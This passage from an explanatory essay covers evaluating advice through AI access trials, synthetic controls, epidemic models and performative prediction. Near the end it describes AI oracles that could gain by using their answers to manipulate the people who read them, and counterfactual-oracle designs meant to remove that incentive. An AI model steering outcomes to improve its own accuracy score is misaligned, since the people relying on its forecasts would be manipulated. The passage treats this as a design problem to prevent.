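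That difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.0 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more. The published analysis, which adjusts for people's characteristics, also found no significant improvement. (It puts the share of cases with a new crime at 25%, compared with 28% in the slides, so its counts may differ slightly.)

Seeing the score influenced the judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that their decisions differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they couldn't see it and 24.5% when they could. But they demanded cash bail about as often either way, and agreeing with the score more often did not make their decisions detectably more accurate.

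The cancellation depends on the advice affecting outcomes only through the decision. It would fail if judges told people their scores and this changed those people's behaviour. The definition of an error also ignores what happens after cash bail. Demanding bail from someone who would commit a crime either way counts as correct, although it doesn't prevent the crime. When judges didn't see the score, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail committed a new crime.

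### How would the score have done on its own?

The score alone did not determine the decision in any arm of the trial, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. When its recommendation matched the judge's decision, both were right or both were wrong. When the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome showed which was right.

The answer is missing only where the judge demanded cash bail against the score's recommendation, which happened in 9.4% of the cases where the judge hadn't seen the score. Each of these cases could count for or against the score, so the worst-case range for the difference in error rates is at most 19 percentage points wide. Data from the other arm narrow this range.

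The score produced more false positives than the judges even at the end of the range most favourable to it. Whether the judges did better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* finds that they did if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and it did not favour the score at any ratio between 1/100 and 100.

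When the researchers gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an old language model, it was also harsher than the judges. Judges may also have a police affidavit and information from the defence lawyer, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model with the full file would do. All these results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

### Can lenient and strict judges replace a trial?

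Where nobody has run a trial, courts' roughly random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency may provide a substitute. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* cites several studies that use this approach, including *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018).

Suppose a rota sends similar people to two groups of judges. Of every 100 people they see, the lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 commit a crime, and the strict judges release 70, of whom 12 do. If the lenient judges release everyone the strict ones would, plus 20 more, those 20 account for the six extra crimes. The people the two groups disagree about therefore have a 30% chance of committing a crime if released.

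An analyst can use the same records to test an algorithm by having it pick the 20 riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judges released. The outcomes of all 90 are known. If nine of the 20 committed crimes, detaining all 20 would have left 70 people free and reduced the number of crimes to nine, compared with 12 under the strict judges.

This comparison could make the algorithm look better than it is, because the lenient judges had already chosen ten people to detain and may have chosen well. The records can show what would happen if lenient judges detained more people, but not what would happen if they released those ten. The records also cannot show how judges would respond to the algorithm's advice, which is what an access trial measures.

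### The same adviser can help some people and harm others

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a trial in Kenya of an AI business adviser built on GPT-4. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners and gave half of them access to the adviser through WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023. The researchers could compare the two groups' revenues and profits directly, because every business has revenues and profits, whatever its owner decides.

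*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable average effect of access to the AI adviser. But the adviser made owners whose businesses were already doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while more successful owners may have done over 15% better. The gap seems to come from which advice the owners chose to follow, rather than from the questions they asked or the advice they received.

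A panel grading the adviser's answers would therefore have missed the harm. Giving access only to the more successful owners might have been better than giving it to everyone or no one, but the evidence that they benefited is less certain. Newer models might produce different results.

### AI-supported breast screening

The largest of these trials took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women who were randomly assigned to normal screening or to screening with AI. The AI system rated each mammogram's risk and highlighted suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms, and one read the rest.

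Selective labels are a problem here too. Doctors investigate only the women they call back, so a missed cancer stays unknown until someone diagnoses it later. The trial counted these "interval cancers" for about two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers:

| | With AI | Normal screening |
|---|---|---|
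| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, found that AI also saved radiologists time by reducing the number of readings by 44.2%.

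The shares in the last row are harder to interpret because screening affects how many cancers become known. Doctors knew of 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although the lottery should have given both groups about the same number of actual cancers. Comparing cancers found per 1,000 women avoids this problem because the true total, though unknown, is the same on average in both groups, as in Dane County. The rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without.

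AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Unless the difference is due to chance, this suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some may never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers, which Hernström and colleagues consider likely to matter clinically. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit but doesn't establish a reduction.

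The trial also tested more than advice, because the AI system's rating decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. The value of the highlighted areas therefore can't be separated from that of the new division of labour.

### What can go wrong with an access trial?

When the same people work in both arms, what they learn from the advice can affect their decisions without it. The 16 Swedish radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so anything they learned from the AI system could also have improved their work without it. A judge who often sees a risk score may start to apply its logic when the score is hidden. This makes the arms more alike, so comparing them underestimates the adviser's effect.

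Randomising decision-makers instead of cases would reduce the leaks, but the trial would provide much less information. Suppose 20 judges hear 100 cases each, and 5% of the variation in outcomes is due to differences between judges. If the trial assigns each judge to one arm, the 2,000 cases provide only as much information as about 336 independent ones.

Hiding the advice may also fail to restore the way people worked before they had it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for past patients whose diagnoses were known. On questions that the AI model got wrong, the clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Replacing the wrong predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician recovered part of the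 lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw this message left more patients untreated than they had without AI. An access trial withholds advice at random, but people may still think its absence tells them something about the case.

Compliance can also change after the trial. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that people get better at recognising reliable sources if they learn the right answer after each case. In Kenya, 80% of the owners had never used generative AI, so the trial mostly measured how beginners used it. Judges get only one-sided feedback, because they never find out whether a demand for cash bail was unnecessary, and they might come to trust a score without good reason. If they eventually followed it every time, giving them access to the score would have the same effect as requiring them to follow it. In Dane County, that would have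 meant more unnecessary cash bail.

The biggest obstacle is the number of cases needed. Advice matters only when it changes a decision, so its average effect is usually small. If the Dane County score changed 5.6% of decisions (the amount by which disagreement fell), and 70% of those changes corrected an error while 30% introduced one, the error rate would fall by 2.2 percentage points. A simple comparison would need about 20,000 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Even if every change had corrected an error, it would need about 3,300 in each arm, more than three times as many as the interim data contain.

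Rare outcomes make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the Swedish trial's increase in cancer detection was just short of statistical significance even with 80,033 women. Courts and screening programmes can eventually collect enough cases, but a government deciding whether to leave a currency union has only one case.

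## How can the outcome of a single untaken policy be estimated?

A national law or a merger usually happens once, so there is no log of similar decisions to reweight and no large group of cases to randomize. An analyst can still compare the country or firm that acted with others that did not. No single one is likely to be a close match, but a weighted average of several, called a synthetic control, may be. Abadie and Gardeazabal proposed the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, which they compared with a weighted average of two other Spanish regions.

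### Building a synthetic country

Suppose a country lowers its speed limit at the end of year 3, while countries A, B and C keep theirs. The table shows road deaths per million people.

| Year | Country with the new limit | A | B | C | Synthetic country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 66 | 56 | 96 | 70 | 66 |
| 3 | 61 | 52 | 88 | 70 | 61 |
| 4 | 52 | 48 | 84 | 70 | 57 |
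| 5 | 43 | 44 | 80 | 70 | 53 |

A, B and C form the donor pool, the units that did not take the action. The analyst gives each donor *j* a weight *w*ⱼ of zero or more, and the weights must add up to one. The analyst chooses the weights so that the donors' weighted average best matches the country's record before the new limit. Here the weights are 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and zero for C.

The weights then stay fixed, and the estimated effect in year *t* is the gap between the real country and the synthetic one:

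*Y*ₜ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼₜ.

The gap is −5 deaths per million in year 4 and −10 in year 5. Deaths fell by 18 per million between years 3 and 5, but they would have fallen by 8 anyway. C looked like a perfect match in year 1, but an analyst who used it alone would have estimated the year 5 effect at −27.

Real applications also match characteristics such as income and prices, and the fit is only approximate. The limits on the weights keep the synthetic country within the range of the donors.

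Countries also differ in ways that nobody records, such as driving habits, and their influence may change over time. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, show why matching over a long period helps. A combination of donors that tracks a country for many years probably shares its unrecorded characteristics, whereas a match over three years could be a coincidence. If the record is long enough, they suggest using the earlier part to choose the matching criteria and the later part to check the fit.

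An ordinary standard error gives little information about whether the match would have lasted without the action. Abadie and colleagues use placebo tests instead. The analyst pretends that each donor in turn took the action, builds a synthetic version of it and measures the gap between the two. With *J* donors, the probability that the real case has the largest gap by chance is 1/(*J* + 1), if every unit was equally likely to take the action. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 25% with three donors, and reaching the usual 5% takes at least 19.

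### California's tobacco programme

In November 1988, Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Smoking in California was already falling faster than in the rest of the country, so comparing California with the average state would have exaggerated the effect.

Abadie and colleagues removed states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, which left 38 donor states. Synthetic California was 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. In 1988 its cigarette sales were 91.6 packs per person, compared with 90.1 in the real California and 114.2 in the average donor state.

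After the vote, California's actual sales were lower than the estimate of what they would have been without the programme. The gap averaged almost 20 packs per person from 1989 to 2000, a drop of about 25%, and reached about 26 packs by 2000. For 1997 the estimated reduction was 24 packs, while an earlier regression study had found 14. The earlier study compared California with the rest of the country, including states that had copied its programme, which probably explains part of the difference.

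For the placebo tests, Abadie and colleagues divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before, so that states with a poor match wouldn't appear to show large effects. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states, which gives a probability of 1/39, or 2.6%. California wasn't chosen at random, so this figure is best read as a rank. None of the 19 donor states that fitted about as well as California showed such a large fall.

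### Brexit

The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, but its trading terms didn't change until January 2021. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) list earlier synthetic estimates of the GDP loss. Born and colleagues put it at 1.7% to 2.5% by 2018, Springford at 5.5% by mid-2022, and Alabrese and colleagues at 5% to 10% by 2022.

Bloom and colleagues compared the UK with 33 countries, using a synthetic control and four simpler sets of weights. By early 2025, UK GDP per person had grown by 6% to 10% less than in the comparison countries, with the synthetic control near the top of that range. After adding evidence from individual firms, they estimated a loss of 6% to 8%. Axios' *The cost of Brexit, 10 years later* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update kept this range for the end of 2025. The update reduced the estimated loss of business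 investment from 12% to 18% down to 12% to 13%. In November 2026, Kommersant's *Выход Великобритании из ЕС сократил темпы роста ее экономики на 7,5%* (2026) reported a European Central Bank estimate that GDP per person was 7.5% lower by 2025.

Part of the increase over time is real. The 2018 estimates cover a period when Britain was still in the single market, so they mostly measure the effects of the vote itself, such as the uncertainty it caused. The damage then built up over several years. But timing can't explain why estimates for 2022 ranged from 5% to 10%.

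The choice of donors explains much of the rest. Bloom and colleagues' synthetic UK is 61.4% American, 10.9% Estonian, 9.5% Greek, 6.7% Italian and 4.4% Irish, with small shares of three other countries. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, objects that the United States has since had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom. With a 61.4% weight, every 5% of extra American growth from such causes raises the synthetic UK by about 3%, all of which looks like a cost of Brexit.

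Aldrick (2026), in *How the UK's Options for Rebuilding Ties With Europe Stack Up*, describes how Bloomberg Economics tested this. A similar synthetic UK gave a loss of 9.6%. Removing Ireland reduced it to about 6%, and assuming that America's lead in growth had stayed at its level before 2016 reduced it to 3.4%. Ireland matters so much because of its growth, which Aldrick puts at an average of 7% a year since the referendum and Bloomberg attributes to low taxes. Nine years of growth at that rate, with Ireland weighted at 4.4%, would raise the synthetic UK's output by 3.7% even if no other donor had grown.

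America's growth doesn't account for all of the estimated loss, though. Bloom and colleagues' smallest estimate, 6%, came from weights that favour large, nearby European economies. Brexit very probably made Britain poorer, but the size of the loss depends on how much of America's later growth Britain would have shared, which can't be determined from data from before 2016.

### When the comparison breaks down

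The policy must not affect the donors. California's campaign may have spread anti-smoking attitudes to other states, which would make its effect look too small. Smuggling would make the effect look too large, because smuggled cigarettes don't appear in sales data based on tax receipts. Brexit probably hurt the UK's European donors too. If it cut their GDP by 1%, a measured gap of 8% would mean a true loss of about 9%. Mergers are especially difficult because if two airlines merge and raise their fares, their rivals can raise theirs too, so the most similar airlines may be the worst donors.

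No other shock should hit the treated unit differently from its donors after the decision. Springford and Spisak (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, note that Brexit coincided with Covid, the energy shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, high inflation and frequent changes in domestic policy. When Bloom and colleagues ran a placebo test that gave every country an imaginary shock in 2016, the UK came out at the bottom. This shows that the UK did unusually badly, but a placebo test can't separate Brexit's effect from the effects of the other shocks.

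Bloom and colleagues therefore also compared British firms that had close ties to the EU before the vote with firms that had few, adjusting for the effects of Covid that each firm reported. They generally found smaller losses this way than by comparing countries. Spillover is again one likely reason, since firms with no direct ties to the EU also lost business when their customers did.

Another weakness is that the analyst has many choices to make. Urban Institute's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy* (2017) reruns the California analysis with different past outcomes, predictors, averaging periods and weights, all of which an analyst has to choose. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom showed in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls* (2020) that these choices give an analyst considerable room to search for a result that looks significant, at least when the records are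 as short as in typical applications. If seven specifications were unrelated, there would be a 30% chance that at least one passed a 5% test by luck. Real specifications overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a reader who sees only the published specification can't tell how many others the analyst tried.

Finally, some units have no match. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any state in the donor pool in every year before 1988, so no average of the others could match its sales. Before the programme, the average squared gap between its actual and estimated sales was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is this poor. The countries and firms whose decisions people most want to judge are often unusual, so they may be hard to match too.

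### Options that nobody tried

Synthetic California estimates what would have happened without Proposition 99. It doesn't show what the tax would have achieved without the campaigns, or whether a 50-cent tax would have worked better, because no donor state tried either policy.

The same problem affects the firm that chose Poland over Spain. If the analyst built a synthetic firm from companies that stayed at home, the comparison would estimate the benefit of entering Poland over staying at home. To judge the adviser's choice between the two markets, the analyst would need donor firms that went to Spain. If there are none, or the rejected option is new, the analyst needs a model that can predict the outcomes of actions nobody has taken.

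A structural model consists of equations for how people and firms make decisions. An agent-based model simulates many individuals who follow set rules and react to each other. In both cases, the analyst adjusts the model until it reproduces what happened under the chosen action, then changes only the policy and runs the model again.

*Brexit and Non Tariff Barriers* (2025) uses a structural model of three trading economies. In the model, higher trade costs from Brexit reduce British imports from the EU by 23.7% and exports to it by 18.6%, and the new non-tariff barriers lower output per person by 1.2% in the long run. A second model, the National Institute's NiGEM, gives similar results for the same shock.

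The Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Brexit is estimated to have hit the UK economy* reports a much larger estimate from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a loss of 5% to 6% by 2035. Its researchers assumed a permanent increase in uncertainty and lower productivity as well as less trade. So the two figures differ largely because the modellers made different assumptions, and agreement between two models given the same shock is only weak evidence that either is right.

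Unlike synthetic controls, models can compare options that Britain never tried. Bloomberg Economics used a trade model to put the long-run cost of Brexit at 2.5% of GDP. It estimated that rejoining the customs union would recover 0.4 percentage points, a Swiss-style set of agreements 0.8, and access to the single market for goods alone 1.2.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle the untaken branch

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Flaxman and colleagues fitted a model of transmission to deaths in 11 countries. They estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May, and they attributed nearly all of the effect to lockdowns.

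In the model, transmission could change only when a government introduced a measure. In the scenario without measures, people therefore carried on as before while hospitals filled up. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that people would have changed their behaviour even without intervention, which would have reduced the number of deaths.

An estimate of a lockdown's effect depends on what the modeller assumes would have happened without it. Suppose that each infected person infects three others before a lockdown and 0.7 afterwards, and that each round of infection takes five days. After 30 days, new infections fall from 1,000 per round to about 118. One modeller assumes that, without a lockdown, each infected person would have continued to infect three others. Another assumes that frightened people would have cut their contacts enough to reduce that number to 1.2.

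| | New infections per round after 30 days |
|---|---|
| With the lockdown, in both models | 118 |
| Without it, if each person infects 3 others | 729,000 |
| Without it, if each person infects 1.2 others | 2,986 |

Both models fit the recorded epidemic perfectly, but in one the lockdown prevents about 250 times as many infections in that round as in the other. This calculation ignores immunity, which would slow the larger epidemic. More data from the country that locked down wouldn't show which model is right.

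Soltesz and colleagues replied in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020), using the original code. They accepted that the measures had reduced the spread of the virus, but showed that the data could not reliably establish how much each one had contributed. For example, Sweden had no lockdown, yet its epidemic slowed too, and the model fitted this by estimating a far larger effect for Sweden's ban on public events than for similar bans elsewhere.

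The objection is strongest against the claim that lockdowns caused nearly all of the epidemic's slowdown, but it doesn't show that they had little effect. The 3.1 million figure is best read as a comparison with a scenario no government could have chosen, in which nobody reacted to the epidemic.

### Can language models simulate the people affected?

Analysts can also use language models to estimate the outcome of an untaken policy. The analyst describes a person and a policy to the model and asks how that person would respond, instead of writing rules for simulated people. Researchers can check the model's answers against experiments, where they know how people responded to both options.

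Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, using GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for unpublished studies the model couldn't have seen in training.

Predicting individuals is harder. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) compared members of an American survey panel with "digital twins", language models given detailed information about each person. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, and the personal details did little to improve predictions of the average answer.

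The first result matters more for judging a policy, because a government usually wants to know the average effect. But the correlation could be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice the true one. The experiments also mostly measured what people said shortly after reading something. The effect of leaving a trading bloc depends on years of investment, bargaining and retaliation, and there are no experiments on whole countries to check a simulation against. Newer models may well predict survey answers better, but that wouldn't show that they can predict effects of this kind.

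### Registering the estimate in advance

Abadie and colleagues point out that an analyst can choose a synthetic control without seeing any outcomes from after the decision. An adviser could therefore register the whole calculation before the decision takes effect. For the speed limit, the registered document would contain:

1. the outcome, its data source and the date of the final comparison;
2. the donor pool, with a rule for removing any country that later changes its own limit;
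3. the predictors, the years used for matching, the resulting weights and the computer code;
4. the placebo test and the worst fit that the analyst will accept;
5. the adviser's forecast of the gap, along with any rival forecasts.

Suppose the adviser forecasts a gap of −8 deaths per million in year 5 and a critic forecasts zero. The estimated gap is −10, so the adviser's squared error is 4 and the critic's is 100. The forecasts can be scored this way even though nobody can observe the true gap, but the scores are only as reliable as the synthetic country. If the government keeps the old limit, there is no gap to measure, and the forecasts can be tested only in a similar country that lowers its limit.

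Registration prevents a search for a convenient specification, but it doesn't protect against a bad donor. Weights fixed in June 2016 could still have given the United States most of the weight in the synthetic UK. The registration should therefore also commit the analyst to reporting the result with each important donor left out. Bloomberg did this for Ireland, but only after seeing Ireland's growth.

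For a simulation, the adviser would deposit the code, its predictions for every option, and any assumptions about how people would behave without the policy. Once the decision maker has acted, anyone can check the prediction for the chosen option. If that prediction were badly wrong, there would be good reason to distrust the others. An accurate prediction would be weaker evidence that the others are right, since the two lockdown models would both have passed this check.

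## How does advice change the outcomes used to judge it?

Advice can change the outcome that people later use to judge it in two ways. It can change which action the decision maker takes. For example, a forecaster paid for accuracy can profit by steering a firm towards a predictable market. Advice can also change how patients, customers, markets or rivals behave, even if the action stays the same.

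Suppose the firm has already decided to enter Poland when its consultant publishes a forecast that the venture will earn $6 million. The forecast would have been right if it had stayed private. But two rivals read it and enter Poland too, so the firm earns only $4 million. Publishing the forecast caused the $2 million error that is now on the consultant's record.

A published prediction's influence on its own outcome is called a performative effect. The Polish forecast was self-negating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which a navigation app predicts the fastest route home from a concert and so many drivers take it that it becomes congested. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

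### Can a published forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a self-consistent forecast, one that is correct after they have reacted (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

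Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an election in which confident forecasts keep the favourite's supporters at home. If the favourite's chance is *p* without a forecast and a pollster publishes *r*, the chance becomes

0.5*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*, where *s* = 4(*r* − 0.5)².

Suppose *p* is 90%. Publishing a forecast of 90% reduces the favourite's chance to 64%, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of about 78% would be right, because publishing it reduces the chance to that same figure.

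Simon argued that if small changes in a published forecast have only small effects, there is always a forecast that equals the chance resulting from its publication. On a square graph, let the published chance run from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting chance run from 0 to 1 up the side. The line relating them runs from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square, so if it has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal, where the two chances are equal.

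The line may touch the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

*r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9).

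Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Each would be perfectly accurate, but the bank's customers would much prefer the first.

### What does paying for accuracy reward?

Even if there is only one self-consistent forecast, an ordinary scoring rule may reward a different one. In another of Chan's models, the true chance drifts towards the forecast. Suppose the chance after a report *r* is

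*q* = 0.2*r* + 0.8*p*,

and *p* is 0.3. An honest report of 0.3 leaves the chance at 0.3, so it is self-consistent. The expected Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)² = 0.24 − 0.28*r* + 0.6*r*²,

which is lowest at *r* = 0.28/1.2, or about 0.233. The outcome then occurs with a chance of about 0.287, so the report is more than five percentage points too low. The expected penalty is 0.2073, compared with 0.2100 for honesty.

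Reporting slightly less than 0.3 barely reduces accuracy, but it makes the event rarer and so easier to predict. An expert who thinks the event is more likely than not gains by reporting a probability higher than they believe. The distortion grows quickly with the forecast's influence. If the weights were 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the best report would be zero, although the event would still happen 18% of the time.

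Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations of 948 situations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

In the bank example, the distortion is dangerous. Their formula gives these results under the Brier score:

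| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It is slightly inaccurate, but it nearly guarantees the run.

### Medical models that stay accurate while harming patients

A prediction can also come true because someone acts on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients whom it would have helped.

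Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When the hospital treated everyone, 50 of the first group and 70 of the second survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, 20 of the first group survive. The new policy therefore causes 30 more deaths within six months.

Doctors often check a model's discrimination, which is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Here discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because the gap between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model had improved.

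Conversely, a useful model can appear worse because people acted on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and doctors give the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. The model has helped to prevent 25 heart attacks, but its discrimination falls from 0.70 to 0.56. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same pattern in models that predict which patients will return to hospital. A warning leads to extra care, which may prevent the return.

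Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. For example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of survival should survive. The radiotherapy model would fail this check, because it predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But the heart attack model would fail too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference to the outcome.

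These results cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In that case, an analyst can detect harm from a change in discrimination if they also know the old treatment policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In general, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend an access trial that randomises caregivers.

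Retraining the model on new data would make the radiotherapy problem harder to notice. The model would learn to predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 20% of them would survive, so the predictions would be perfectly calibrated.

### Why accurate predictions may be undesirable

Simon's argument doesn't show how to find a self-consistent forecast, and it fails if the line has a jump. Jumps are common in practice. For example, a school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold.

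Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always learn to make predictions that match outcomes on average, however people react to them. The forecaster may need to choose at random between slightly different predictions, and needs many cases to learn from. Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the guaranteed limit on the error. This answers Morgenstern's objection for a school system with thousands of students, but not for a government that publishes a single forecast about a currency union.

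Perdomo also shows that these accurate predictions can be the worst ones to make. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the highest any forecast could have. Forecasting either 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01, because the outcome would nearly always match the forecast.

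A forecaster can become more accurate by learning to predict the world as it is or by steering it into a more predictable state. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Perdomo concludes that good predictions sometimes have to steer, but accuracy can't show in which direction. For example, forecasts of a 0% and a 100% chance that a student will drop out score equally well, but the 100% forecast makes nearly every student drop out. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes are desirable before choosing how to forecast them.

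### Predicting the outcome of each response

A forecaster can sometimes keep a forecast from affecting its own accuracy by making a separate prediction for each way people might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one is certain. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and an outbreak follows any lower forecast. But the prediction "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do.

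This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response specified in the prediction, and if nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. It would fail if the forecast also frightened people into staying at home without an order. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point about loans. A bank can predict default separately for each interest rate, but customers may also change how they pay their bills to get a better credit score.

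Only the chosen response's outcome is observed, so an expert paid for accuracy may still steer the decision. One remedy is to make several predictors compete for a fixed total payment. Boeken and colleagues propose another for a decision maker who knows that the best option beats the others by at least some minimum amount. Suppose the firm pays its consultant 5% of the profit, and the best market's expected profit is at least $1 million higher than any other's. Steering the firm to a worse market would cost the consultant at least $50,000 in expected pay. The firm can therefore add an accuracy bonus of up to just under $50,000, even for a forecast of how widely profits might vary. The earlier proof that a firm can't pay for such details doesn't apply here, because it depended on options that were almost equally good.

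### Hiding some of the predictions

Another approach is to score only predictions that nobody read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a subsystem occasionally hides the answer from the users, and that the oracle's incentives depend only on those occasions. The oracle therefore can't gain by using its answer to influence people.

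In the drift example, the chance of the event is 0.3 whenever the report stays hidden, so the best report is 0.3. The method resembles a decision market in which bets count only when the choice is made at random.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen without its prediction, which may differ from what will happen. In the election example, it would forecast a 90% chance for the favourite, and publishing that forecast would reduce the chance to 64%. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead people to prevent those risks.

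Hiding warnings can do harm, however. If a health agency hides 5% of its outbreak warnings, 10 of every 200 threatened towns get no warning, and the agency can score its warnings only on those 10. The hiding also has to be complete, because people who notice that a forecast is missing may read something into its absence, as clinicians apparently did when an AI model deferred to them. And because nobody acts on the hidden predictions, their scores don't show whether following the advice helps.

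*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a version in which the answer is hidden only in the AI system's internal model of the world. Nobody misses a warning this way, but there are no real cases of hidden answers to check the system's answers against. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design instead limits how much information an answer can contain, which leaves less room for manipulation.

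### Scoring rules for predictions that influence outcomes

For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error in the best-scoring forecast as small as desired. Under these rules, the penalty for a given mistake grows exponentially with the forecast. In the drift example, keeping the error to one percentage point would make the penalty for a small mistake near 67% about 28 times as large as for the same mistake near 50%. Keeping the error to a tenth of a point would make it about 300 trillion times as large.

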